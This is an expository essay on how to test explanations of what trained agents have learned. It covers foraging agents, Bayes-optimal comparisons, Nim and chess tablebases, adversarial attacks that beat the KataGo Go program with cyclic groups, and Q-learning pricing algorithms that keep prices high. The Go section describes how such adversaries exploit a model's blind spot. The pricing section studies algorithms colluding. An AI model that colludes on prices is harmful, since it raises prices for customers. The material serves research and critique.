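A forager can leave a food patch at the right moment without calculating an average yield. In one proposal from neuroscience, *evidence accumulation*, an internal total rises as reasons to leave build up, and the animal leaves when the total reaches a threshold.

Hayden, Pearson and Platt (2011), in *Neuronal basis of sequential foraging decisions in a patchy environment*, reported activity of this kind in monkeys' dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a brain area involved in monitoring rewards. According to *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience*, the neurons' firing rate rose during a visit to a patch and reached the threshold soonest on the visits the monkeys ended earliest. When travel took longer, the firing rate rose more slowly and the threshold was higher. Both changes keep the monkey in the patch longer.

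Wispinski and colleagues looked for the same signs in the memory layer of one trained agent, using 3,790 visits to patches. Several of the layer's 256 units behaved as the theory predicts. In their example unit, activity soon after arrival rose faster on visits that ended early. The difference was significant for 19 steps in a row, but small. At step 20, the correlation between the slope and how late the agent left was −0.12, so the slope accounted for between 1% and 2% of the variation in leaving time.

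A pattern across the whole layer showed similar results. The researchers had chosen it in an exploratory analysis because it captured several effects seen in the monkeys, so the resemblance is less surprising. A flexible search can turn up support for incompatible algorithms, as Méloux and colleagues found in their tiny networks.

The theory also includes a fixed threshold, for which the evidence was mixed. The traces seemed to converge just before the agent left, but in the layer-wide pattern their final levels differed significantly between most groups of visits. In the example unit, only the latest departures differed from the rest.

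The agent learned the same adjustment to longer travel as the monkeys, but appeared to make it differently. Its activity covered a larger range between arrival and departure, as it would with a raised threshold, but the slope did not change significantly. With so many visits, a large change in slope would have been hard to miss. Wispinski and colleagues write that their results do not necessarily mean that the agents, or animals, accumulate evidence.

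A unit that tracks how close the agent is to the patch's edge might well show the same faster rise in activity before an early departure. The fading colour can't explain the faster rise, because the patch darkened in the same way on every visit. One could test whether the unit affects the decision by raising its activity partway through a visit and seeing whether the agent leaves sooner.

### Different rules, same leaving time

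Davidson and El Hady (2019), in *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process*, show mathematically that quite different internal rules can produce identical decisions. In their model, the forager's internal total $x$ starts at zero and changes according to

$$\tau\,dx = (\alpha - r(t))\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

Here $r(t)$ is the food arriving, $\alpha$ is a constant drift, $\tau$ sets the time scale and the last term is random noise. The forager leaves when $x$ reaches a threshold. Many values of $\alpha$, each with its own threshold, can give exactly the leaving time in Charnov's theorem if there is no noise, the food arrives continuously and the forager knows the average yield.

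In the patch that starts at 1 unit of food per step and decays at 0.01, with a travel time of 50 steps, foragers with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$ both leave at step 86. The forager with $\alpha = 1$ adds up the shortfall between the current yield and that of a fresh patch, and leaves when the total reaches about 28. The forager with $\alpha = 0$ counts food and leaves after about 58 units. Finding food makes the first forager more inclined to stay and the second more inclined to leave.

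Changing a single visit without warning would tell them apart. The table adds two simpler rules and gives the step at which each forager would leave.

| Internal rule | Ordinary patch | 10 extra units of food at step 20 | Patch that decays twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares current yield with a remembered average | 86 | 86 | 43 |
| Adds up the shortfall in yield | 86 | 102 | 64 |
| Counts the food collected | 86 | 65 | never |
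| Times the visit | 86 | 86 | 86 |

Wispinski and colleagues trained agents that receive their last reward as an input, so it would be easy to supply the extra food. Analysing the agents' ordinary visits, however many there are, can distinguish these rules only through random variation in those visits.

Timing is a plausible mechanism in animals too. *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions* (Sutlief, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues for a timer that resets when the animal receives a reward, and places it in a different part of the brain, the dorsomedial striatum. The biological theory of how foragers decide is much less settled than the theory of when they should leave. An agent whose activity resembles the monkey recordings would match one contested account of the mechanism.

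### Do world models explain good foraging?

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) offer a different kind of explanation in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They used three algorithms to train agents in a two-dimensional version of the task, with patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. One algorithm, DreamerV2, learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the agent's future observations and rewards. The other two, PPO and R2D2, are *model-free*, meaning that they learn without such a predictor.

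R2D2 showed no sign of learning, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. DreamerV2 left patches close to the time given by Charnov's theorem, though usually a little late. PPO stayed far too long, and its average stay was longest where the patches were closest together, which is where the theorem prescribes the shortest stay. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the adaptability of agents like DreamerV2 "entirely to the concept of a world model".

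The agents discounted future rewards but were compared with the undiscounted optimum. This difference hardly matters with patches this close. By the paper's formula, the best stay ranges from about 24 steps for the nearest patches to 40 for the farthest. DreamerV2's discount factor of 0.995 would lengthen these stays by less than two steps, and a factor of 0.99 by less than four, so discounting can't explain PPO's long stays.

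PPO's wandering is a more promising explanation. The formula assumes that the agent travels in a straight line, but PPO took meandering routes between patches. An agent that takes 30 steps to cover 9 squares should stay in each patch for about 69 steps, not 40. Some of PPO's delay in leaving may therefore have been a sensible response to its poor navigation. But PPO wandered more when the patches were farther apart, so wandering does not explain why it stayed longest when they were close.

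PPO evidently failed to learn the task well, and the lack of a world model is only one possible reason. Fonseca and colleagues did not tune any of the algorithms and based each learning curve on three training runs. The scale of the rewards could also have mattered. They report a starting yield of 30 per step and cite Wispinski and colleagues for it, but the earlier study used one-thirtieth. This difference doesn't change the optimum, but it may affect learning, because PPO's settings included a limit of 10 on its value function's errors, which can block learning when returns run into the thousands.

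DreamerV2 was set to pass each reward through tanh, a function that levels off at 1. With the reported starting yield of 30, the transformed reward would have stayed above 0.99 for the first 200 steps in a patch, and the agent would have had almost no reason to leave after 24 or 40 steps. Either the starting yield or the transformation is probably misreported.

The model-free agents that Wispinski and colleagues trained in the earlier study are a counterexample to the strong form of the claim, because their average leaving time was within one step of the discounted optimum. They trained for 120 million steps, compared with 1.5 million here. The tasks differ, so the step counts are not directly comparable, but they suggest the weaker claim that a world model helps an agent learn to forage from less experience.

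Fonseca and colleagues also turned DreamerV2's predictions into pictures. These "dreams" showed the patch fading and the layout of the map, which the researchers take as evidence that the agent foresees depletion and plans its departure. The pictures do show that the world model learned how patches behave, but DreamerV2 uses imagined sequences to train its policy, not to choose each action. Each imagined sequence was 15 steps long, shorter than any of the optimal stays in a patch, so the agent also relied on a learned estimate of the value of later steps.

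A more direct test would keep DreamerV2 and alter only how its world model predicts depletion, so that patches in the imagined sequences never deplete. An agent that relies on foreseeing depletion should then learn to stay in patches too long. Tuning PPO and training it for longer would test the other half of the claim.

### Comparing an agent with a Bayes-optimal one

The foraging studies looked for resemblances between an agent and a theory. Mikulik and colleagues more systematically compared an agent's internal states, step by step, with those of the best possible agent.

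The agents were *meta-trained*, meaning each episode presented a new task from the same family and the agent had to use its memory to work out which task it faced. The best solution, called *Bayes-optimal*, starts from the true odds of each task, updates them by Bayes' rule after every observation, and acts on the result.

The simplest case is predicting a biased coin. In each episode, the program picks a new probability of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and flips the coin 20 times. Before each flip, the agent states how likely heads is. After $h$ heads and $k$ tails, the Bayes-optimal prediction is

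$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{h+k+2}$$

| Flips so far | Heads, tails | Best prediction for heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| heads | 1, 0 | 2/3 |
| heads, tails | 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| heads, tails, heads | 2, 1 | 3/5 |
| tails, heads, heads | 2, 1 | 3/5 |

The Bayes-optimal agent needs to remember only the two counts. Twenty flips can produce more than a million different sequences but only 21 different counts of heads.

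The behavioural comparison is straightforward. Both agents see the same flips, and the researchers add up the differences between their predictions, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. To compare the computations, they used an idea from computer science. One machine *simulates* another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first, so that the two then move through matching states and give the same outputs. For the coin task, the test works like this:

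1. Show both agents the same 500 sequences of flips and record their states after each flip. The Bayes-optimal agent's state is its two counts, and the network's is the 64 numbers in its memory.
2. Compress the 64 numbers into the two combinations that vary most. For this task, these captured 94% of the variation.
3. Train a small translator network to turn the compressed state into the two counts, and measure its error on 500 new sequences.
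4. Give the translated counts to the Bayes-optimal agent and check whether its prediction matches the network's own.
5. Repeat in the other direction by translating the counts into a memory state, placing that state in the network and checking its prediction.

Mikulik and colleagues compared trained agents with Bayes-optimal ones on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, with ten training runs each. The trained agents behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayes-optimal ones. In the illustrated episodes, this held for 30 steps, although training episodes had lasted only 20. Translating the trained agents' states into the Bayes-optimal agents' states gave nearly identical outputs. The reverse translation worked less well, and on some tasks the trained agents' outputs were noticeably different.

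The likely explanation, according to the researchers, is that the networks store more information than they need. The Bayes-optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, but the network may not be. Suppose one number in its memory is 0.2 after the first order and 0.6 after the second. A translator from the network's state to the agent's can map both to "two heads, one tail". A translator in the other direction receives only the counts, so its best estimate is 0.4, which is wrong both times.

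### What does a successful translation establish?

One could argue that only the direction that worked matters. A calculator may have many electrical states that all stand for the number 7, and it still does arithmetic. Similarly, a network could have many memory states for one pair of counts and still do Bayesian updating. The paper's title, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, is defensible in this sense.

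This direction is too easy to pass. A network could store the complete list of flips and predict correctly without using counts, and a powerful translator could then compute the counts from the list. The outputs would also match, because both agents predict well. Success in this direction therefore shows little more than that the network behaves well and retains enough information. Compressing the network's states makes the translation harder but does not rule this out. The untrained networks show the problem, as their states matched the theory's on some tasks because even a random network tends to give each history its own memory state.

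The reverse direction is more demanding, since it requires the network to treat histories with the same counts alike, and it involves placing a state in the network and observing the output. The agreement was incomplete in this direction. Mikulik and colleagues also studied only tasks with known optimal solutions, and they note that training may not reach the optimum in more complex tasks.

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the test on six classes of task. In one, Tiger, the agent gains 10 points if it opens the door hiding a treasure and loses 100 if it opens the door hiding a tiger. It can also listen for an unreliable clue, losing 1 point each time. The Bayes-optimal agent tracks one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. If clues are right 80% of the time, two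 matching clues make it 94% confident of the tiger's location, which is enough to make opening the other door worthwhile.

Conventional meta-trained agents earned close to the best possible return in all but two tasks, but translating the Bayes-optimal states into theirs still produced large errors. A second kind of agent, which also learned to predict its next observation and reward, earned similar returns and had internal states much closer to the Bayes-optimal ones. Both kinds passed information through a layer of the same size, so a narrow layer alone does not explain the difference. Agents with near-identical scores on a task could therefore represent it differently, and only the second kind would fit the explanation that an agent tracks only the probability.

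One of the two exceptions, the "oracle bandit", shows how misleading behaviour can be. Nine of its levers pay 1 point and a tenth pays 5. An eleventh pays 1 point or less, but the amount identifies the best lever, so a payout of 0.3 means that lever 3 is the best. The conventional agent learned to pull the eleventh lever first, which looked like finding out which lever was best, but it then failed to use the information consistently.

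Kuo and colleagues also report that better internal states help agents cope with change. They trained agents on a Tiger task with a moving tiger and clues that were right 70% of the time, then raised the accuracy to 80%. The predictive agents scored −15.9 on average and the conventional ones −25.6. But the conventional agents had already fallen short of the optimum on the training task, which was the other exception, so a fairer comparison would start from a task that both kinds of agent had mastered.

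### The same question about transformers

More recent studies compare transformers, the type of network behind language models, with exact Bayesian solutions. These networks predict sequences rather than choose actions, but the difficulty is the same.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) recovers a network's implied beliefs about a coin from sequences the network generates. The network's starting and updated beliefs were both close to the exact answers. This is a strong behavioural result, and more detailed than a match in average error. But since the method uses only the network's predictions, any network with the same predictions would give the same result, whatever it computed internally.

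*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) examines the internals of small transformers that closely matched the exact uncertainty. Switching off their components one at a time showed that one in the first layer mattered far more than the others. In a second task, networks trained on sequences of 20 steps were tested on sequences of 30 and 50. Their errors grew smoothly, with no jump at step 20. The paper interprets this as a sign that the networks apply a rule afresh at each step, since a network that had memorised answers for 20 steps should have failed abruptly at the 21st. The test rules out that kind of memorisation, but several step-by-step rules could produce the same smooth curve.

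*Learning Source Structure* (2026) tests whether a transformer follows the Bayesian solution instead of assuming that it does. It calculates how an ideal predictor would respond to controlled changes to the source of the data, then checks whether the transformer responds the same way. A network with a good average score could still fail this test.

Such checks are needed because training does not always lead to the Bayes-optimal solution for the training data. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* describes earlier experiments in which transformers learned to fit lines from a few examples. The training tasks came from a fixed list, so the best strategy was to memorise the list and work out which task was in use. With a short list, the networks did so. With longer lists, they instead learned a general method that would work for tasks outside the list, even though memorising was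 still optimal for the training data. Assuming that a well-trained network must be optimal would have led to the wrong explanation of what the networks trained on longer lists had learned.

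## What do solved games reveal that winning hides?

An agent can win most of its games without having learned the principle that makes its moves good. Results alone rarely show this, because the agent can steer the game towards positions it handles well. In a solved game, the result of perfect play is known, sometimes from every possible position, so researchers can also check the agent's moves in positions it would seldom reach.

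### Nim and the nim-sum

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from several heaps. A player may take any number of counters, but only from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901. Write the heap sizes in binary, then mark each column 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. The result is the *nim-sum*. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, it is 2:

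| | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heap of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heap of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A player who has to move when the nim-sum is zero will lose to a perfect opponent. Any move changes exactly one heap, so it changes at least one column and makes the nim-sum nonzero. When the nim-sum is nonzero, the player to move can always bring it back to zero. Here the only way to do that is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1, since 1, 4 and 5 have a nim-sum of zero. A player who restores zero every time eventually takes the last counter, because an empty board also has a nim-sum of zero.

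Nim is an *impartial* game, meaning that both players have the same moves available in any position. (Chess is not, because each player moves only their own pieces.) According to the Sprague-Grundy theorem, every position in a finite impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The size of that heap is

$$G(s) = \operatorname{mex}\{G(s') : s' \text{ can be reached from } s \text{ in one move}\}$$

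where mex is the smallest non-negative whole number missing from the set. Suppose players may take only one or two counters at a time. An empty heap has value 0, a heap of one has value 1 and a heap of two has value 2. A heap of three can become a heap of two or one, so its value is the smallest number other than 2 and 1, which is 0. Whoever has to move on a lone heap of three therefore loses. When several such games are played side by side, the nim-sum of their values shows who is winning, so an agent that can't learn nim-sums will probably struggle with many other impartial games.

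### Champions and experts

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) distinguishes two levels of skill. A *champion* gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, while an *expert* plays the best move in every position that can arise.

Suppose a game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player can win by taking both counters from the heap of two, which leaves an even number of single counters. An agent can easily memorise this opening. But if some of the single counters have already gone, taking both is right only when an even number of them remain. When an odd number remain, the agent should take only one counter from the heap of two. An agent that always took both would be right in about half of these positions.

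To see which level agents reach, Zhou and Riis trained them using the method behind AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. A policy network picks out promising moves, a value network estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both to explore continuations. The policy network then learns to match the moves the search selected, and the value network learns to predict the results of the games. The smallest version of the game had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger versions added heaps of 11 and 13.

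All three agents improved against their own earlier versions, although the seven-heap agent stopped improving after about 420 rounds of training. Their networks, however, were less accurate with more heaps. The policy network found winning moves much more often than random choice did with five heaps, but barely more often with seven. The value network's accuracy fell from 90% with five heaps to just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven.

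A network that always output "win" would match the value network's 90% in the five-heap game. Whatever the sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one size of the fifth makes the nim-sum zero, so only 384 of the 3,840 positions, or 10%, are lost for the player to move. With seven heaps, always outputting "win" would be right in about 94% of positions. Separate scores for won and lost positions would better show what the value network had learned.

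Individual positions give clearer evidence:

| Heaps | Winning move | Policy network's favourite | After a long search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 (start) | Take 9 from the 9 | Take 9 from the 9 (97.9%) | Found the winning move |
| 1, 3, 5, 5, 9 | Take 7 from the 9 | Take 8 from the 9 (97.4%) | Missed it |
| 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10 | Take 10 from the 10 | Take 3 from the 10 (47.4%) | Found it |

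The first two positions differ by only two counters. Someone who saw only the first might conclude that the agent had learned to leave a nim-sum of zero, and the move would fit that explanation. The second position refutes it, because the search spent only about nine of its 4 million simulations on the winning move, even though the value network rated the favoured move as almost certainly losing.

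On the starting position with seven heaps, the policy network gave nearly equal probabilities to all the moves, and 4 million simulations did not help. The paper lists three winning moves, but by the nim-sum, one of them, taking 7 from the heap of 9, loses. The correct move is to take 3 from that heap. The published figures therefore show that the search missed two of the three winning moves, and they do not include a result for the third.

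Winning therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned the principle. Winning requires good moves only in the positions that come up, and beating earlier versions of oneself requires even less. Zhou and Riis measured playing strength only against earlier versions of the same agent, so their results don't show that any of the agents was a true champion either.

### Is the nim-sum to blame?

Zhou and Riis ran two controlled experiments on the five-heap game to test whether the agents failed because the nim-sum is hard to learn or because something else was wrong with the training.

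In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables, which store a separate answer for each position, so they don't have to generalise. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network. This suggests that self-play and search can supply useful training data on a small board, and that the network has trouble generalising from it. The value table did about as well as the value network. They conclude that values are easier to generalise, but the similar results are weak evidence, since a value table or network can score 90% without distinguishing won positions from lost ones.

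The second experiment kept the networks but changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to make the counters last by taking one at a time. The policy network learned this within ten rounds of training, so the board representation was not preventing it from learning. But "always take one" is a very simple rule. The experiment would be better evidence about the nim-sum in particular if the altered game's best strategy were about as complicated as Nim's but did not depend on whether numbers are odd or even.

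The difficulty may well come from *parity*, whether a number is odd or even. Someone who can see most of a chessboard can usually guess who is winning, but in Nim, hiding a single heap can remove all the useful information, so a network gains little from learning part of the rule. Self-play makes this worse because early games are full of mistakes. The player in a winning position often loses, and the value network learns from the wrong label.

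### Have later networks mastered Nim?

As of December 2026, no published agent appears to have mastered Nim on large boards through ordinary self-play, though networks can play it well when researchers give them more help.

In *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, Riis (2024) trained networks on a million examples of 20-heap Nim, each labelled with all the winning moves. A network that saw only the current position chose a winning move 7.9% of the time, close to chance. A network that also saw the position before the opponent's last move did so more than 99.99% of the time.

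The current heaps alone determine the best move, but in every training example the previous position had a nim-sum of zero, which allows a shortcut. A player can take the nim-sum of the changed heap's old and new sizes, then change another heap so that its old and new sizes have the same nim-sum. Suppose the heaps are 1, 4 and 5 and the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. The nim-sum of 5 and 2 is 7. Reducing the 4 to 3 also gives 7 and leaves 1, 3 and 2, which have a nim-sum of zero. The shortcut involves only one changed heap at a time, however many heaps there are.

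So this network may never compute the nim-sum of the board, even though its moves agree almost perfectly with the theory. Testing it on positions where the nim-sum was nonzero before the opponent moved would distinguish the two explanations. For example, if the heaps were 3, 4 and 5 and the opponent reduced the 4 to 2, a player using the nim-sum would reduce the 5 to 1, while a player using the shortcut would reduce it to 3 and lose. The network never saw such cases in training, so a random error would be hard to interpret, but a consistent preference for the shortcut's move would be good evidence that it uses the shortcut.

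Riis also proves that networks with a fixed number of layers, a reasonable size and weights limited to a fixed set of values cannot play Nim perfectly as the number of heaps grows. The proof uses positions like those above with one heap of two and many single counters, where any network that always finds the winning move has in effect computed parity. These networks can't do that for unlimited inputs. The proof doesn't cover networks whose weights or thresholds can scale with input size, and these can represent parity.

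Representing a rule is also much easier than learning it. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) skips learning and converts the rule for three-heap Nim directly into a network's weights, so the explanation that this network uses the nim-sum is true by construction. With up to seven counters in each heap, the network never loses from any of the 448 winning positions, whatever the opponent does.

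### Chess positions with known answers

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that reproduces AlphaZero's method for chess, is far stronger than the Nim agents, but Zhou and Riis found positions where its policy network went wrong. They designed one of these positions to behave like a small game of Nim, with a section of the board where whoever has to move loses. White can win by moving a pawn from c3 to c4, but the policy network gave that move a probability of 20.7% and gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move, a2 to a4.

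The value network, however, gave White a 90.3% chance of winning after the correct move, and the search settled on that move after examining three positions. Leela's policy network therefore misjudges this position, but the program as a whole does not. Search does not always correct the policy network's mistakes. In a position from a game against Stockfish 12, another chess program, White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's policy network preferred a different move, and the search had not found the checkmate after examining more than a million positions.

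An *endgame tablebase*, a database of the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, can show how common such errors are, which single positions can't. Programmers compute it by *retrograde analysis*, working backwards from the end of the game, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. The program starts with all the checkmates, then finds every position from which a player can force one on the next move, and continues until it has classified every position. Tablebases now cover all endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

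Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela with tablebases for three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. This treats every winning move as correct, however slow, so Leela is not penalised for choosing a different route from the tablebase. Their figures for six types of four-piece endgame cover 20.6 million positions and give these overall error rates:

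| | Policy network alone | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early, weak network | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made a mistake in about one position in 29,000, and none in positions with three pieces. Overall error rates can still hide weak areas. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws, and the strong policy network made a mistake in 2% of those draws but in only 0.15% of the wins.

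Leela also tended to make more mistakes at distances from checkmate with fewer positions. This would make sense if it learns common situations better than rare ones. But Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games, and the two may differ.

Search can even introduce an error. In one position, the policy network assigned 35.6% to a winning pawn move and 34.8% to a drawing king move. The value network overrated the king move, so the program chose it in searches of up to 1,600 simulations and switched permanently to the pawn move only after about 2,700. An explanation of the chosen move therefore has to account for the length of the search.

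A tablebase shows whether a move is right but not why a program chose it. To test a claim that Leela follows a particular rule of thumb, one could use the tablebase to find positions where that rule gives the wrong move. If the claim is correct, Leela's policy network should make its mistakes mainly there. If it plays those positions correctly, it is using something more than the rule.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

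Researchers can also look for familiar chess ideas inside the network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes to predict many human concepts accurately from the network's activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and was not rewarded for thinking like a person. Many of these concepts became predictable around the stage of training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later looked for chess concepts that people did not already have.

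Like other probe results, these show that the information is present, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose its moves. The timing doesn't show that either, because many abilities improve together during training.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) went further by combining probes of an AlphaZero-style agent for the board game Hex with tests of whether the agent's behaviour reflected the same concepts. An agent could still pass such tests without using the representation that the probe detects. Changing the network's internal activity would test this more directly. Suppose a probe of a chess network indicates that a king can catch a pawn before it becomes a queen. Researchers could alter the activity until the probe indicates the opposite, then check whether the network switches to the move that would be right if the king were one square farther away. A tablebase would supply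 the correct move for both positions.

### Misjudged groups in Go

Nobody has solved Go on a full-sized board, but some local questions in the game have exact answers. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. Researchers can therefore test the explanation that a program wins because it can tell which groups are safe, even though the best move overall is unknown.

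Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a case where this explanation fails. They trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, known as a cyclic group, and then captures it. The opponent lost to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of its games against KataGo when KataGo considered 4,096 positions per move, enough to play far better than any human, and 72% when KataGo considered 10 million.

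For most of the game, KataGo typically predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win. Often that confidence dropped only one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without help from a computer, so the weakness does not depend on one exact sequence of moves.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network by comparing its activity on two boards that differed by one stone, which completed the ring on one of them. Activity differed sharply in a few channels of one layer, and later training against the attack changed those channels in a similar way. The channels may well be involved in the misjudgement, but a comparison can't establish that they cause it. A stronger test would be to copy their activity from one board to the other and check whether KataGo's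 predicted result changes.

One possible cause of the weakness was KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore have trouble recognising a large ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but cyclic attacks beat it too. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional network, although using one could still contribute to it.

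Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is the more likely cause, since a program that plays only itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its blind spot. That fits the evidence, but adding such opponents did not fix the problem. They trained KataGo over nine rounds against a series of newly trained attackers. The final version could usually beat the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of its games when KataGo considered 512 positions per move. The attackers in the nine rounds all used cyclic groups, and KataGo still played 82% of its training games against itself, so more varied opponents might have helped more.

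KataGo's developers had also added examples of cyclic groups to its regular training from December 2022, and the improved program stopped losing to the original attack. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker that used a larger, more oblong ring. It beat a May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games, even when KataGo considered 65,536 positions per move. Human players handle both kinds of ring easily, so KataGo had probably learned to deal with particular shapes rather than with rings in general.

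## Do pricing algorithms really punish rivals who undercut them?

When two learning algorithms charge high prices, a popular explanation is that each would punish the other for charging less. Economic theory can test this explanation, even though a pricing game usually has no single best strategy because each seller's most profitable strategy depends on the other's. Repeated-game theory, which studies rivals who meet again and again, defines what such a punishment has to achieve. By that standard, some algorithms in very small markets do punish, but the latest evidence goes against the explanation in the simulated market that made it famous.

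### What a punishment scheme requires

A *reward-punishment scheme* keeps prices high if a seller that cuts its price loses more later than it gains immediately, and if its rival finds it worthwhile to carry out the punishment. Without the second condition, the threat of punishment isn't credible.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, use a market simple enough to check both conditions by hand. Sixty customers each buy one unit from the cheaper of two sellers, as long as the price is at most 4. The sellers have no costs and choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. If both charge 4, each earns 120 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 3 takes all the customers and earns 180. Suppose both then charge 1 for a single round, earning 30 each, and go back to 4. With a discount factor of $\delta$ (written $\gamma$ in earlier sections), the cut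 does not pay if

$$120 + 120\,\delta \;\ge\; 180 + 30\,\delta, \qquad \text{that is, } \delta \ge \tfrac{2}{3}$$

At $\delta = 0.95$, staying at 4 is worth 234 over the two rounds and cutting is worth 208.5.

The threat is also credible, because a seller that charged 4 during the punishment round would sell nothing and would delay the return to high prices, which happens only after both have charged 1. A pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither seller can gain by any departure, however long or complicated, from the prices they actually charge. It is *subgame perfect* if the same holds after every possible history of prices, including during a punishment.

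An algorithm learned this rule, known as win-stay, lose-shift, through Q-learning. This method keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry after each action.

### The forced price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence for punishment, using a larger market. Pairs of Q-learning sellers chose among 15 prices. Each seller saw only the two prices from the previous round, so there were 225 possible states. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price, was about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, was about 1.93. The sellers tried random prices less and less often until their choices settled. Across the learning settings tested, their final average profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive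 level to the monopoly level.

High prices alone do not show punishment, because an algorithm may have failed to learn that a lower price is more profitable. To test for punishment, Calvano and colleagues froze the policies and forced one seller to cut its price for one round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller responded by charging about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut lost money in more than 95% of cases, and one-round cuts of other sizes almost always did too.

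Two further results favoured the punishment explanation. After a small forced cut, both sellers then charged even less than the forced price, which Calvano and colleagues thought unlikely in a system that was only returning to its earlier prices. Prices also depended on the conditions that punishment needs. Sellers with no memory of past prices cannot punish, and they made only modest extra profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, where future losses matter much less, the extra profit fell from over 80% of the maximum to 16%.

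The memory result is ambiguous because a seller without memory has 15 table entries to learn instead of 3,375, and may learn them better. The discount factor result is harder to attribute to better learning because changing the discount factor doesn't change the size of the table, although Calvano and colleagues note that it also affects how fast the algorithm learns.

### The same pattern without a punishment scheme

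Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, showed that one seller can cut its price, the other can retaliate, and both can return to high prices even when their strategies are not an equilibrium. Their example has two prices, a low competitive price and a high monopoly price. Both sellers charge the high price unless seller A undercut seller B in the previous round, in which case both charge the low price.

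| Round | Seller A | Seller B | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | high | high | 0.3375 |
| 1 | low (forced) | high | 0.3679 |
| 2 | low | low | 0.2229 |
| 3 | high | high | 0.3375 |

At $\delta = 0.95$, A earns a discounted total of 0.580 over rounds 1 and 2, compared with 0.658 if it had not cut its price. By the forced-cut test, B has punished A successfully. But A never retaliates when B undercuts it. B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.3679 per round, 9% more than it earns by cooperating, so the high prices are not an equilibrium.

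Forcing B to cut its price would have exposed this pair. With more prices, though, a profitable plan may take several steps. For example, a hypothetical seller might earn 10 per round at high prices. If it cuts its price once and then returns to its learned policy, it earns 12, 6 and 8 before getting back to 10, so it makes 26 over three rounds instead of 30. But a different reply to the retaliation might bring the rival straight back to its high price, letting the seller alternate between 12 and 9 indefinitely. The seller would then average 10.5 per round, but a test of one-round cuts would miss this plan.

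With two prices, each seller has 16 possible strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could check all 256 pairs. Of their simulations, 41% reached win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4% reached *grim trigger*, in which a single price cut ends cooperation for good. About 53% reached no equilibrium. So Q-learning can produce real punishment schemes, but it often produces something else. With 15 prices, the number of strategy pairs has 530 digits, which is too many to list.

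### Would any price cut pay?

There is no need to list all the pairs if one seller's policy is already known. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the 15-price market, switched learning off, and calculated the best possible reply to each seller. Let $s$ be the last two prices, $f(s)$ the price that the frozen partner will charge next, and $\pi$ the profit for the round. The best future profit from each state satisfies

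$$V(s) = \max_{p}\,\bigl[\pi(p, f(s)) + \delta\, V(p, f(s))\bigr]$$

This gives one equation for each of the 225 states. Solving them together covers every plan of any length, including those that take the partner's retaliation into account.

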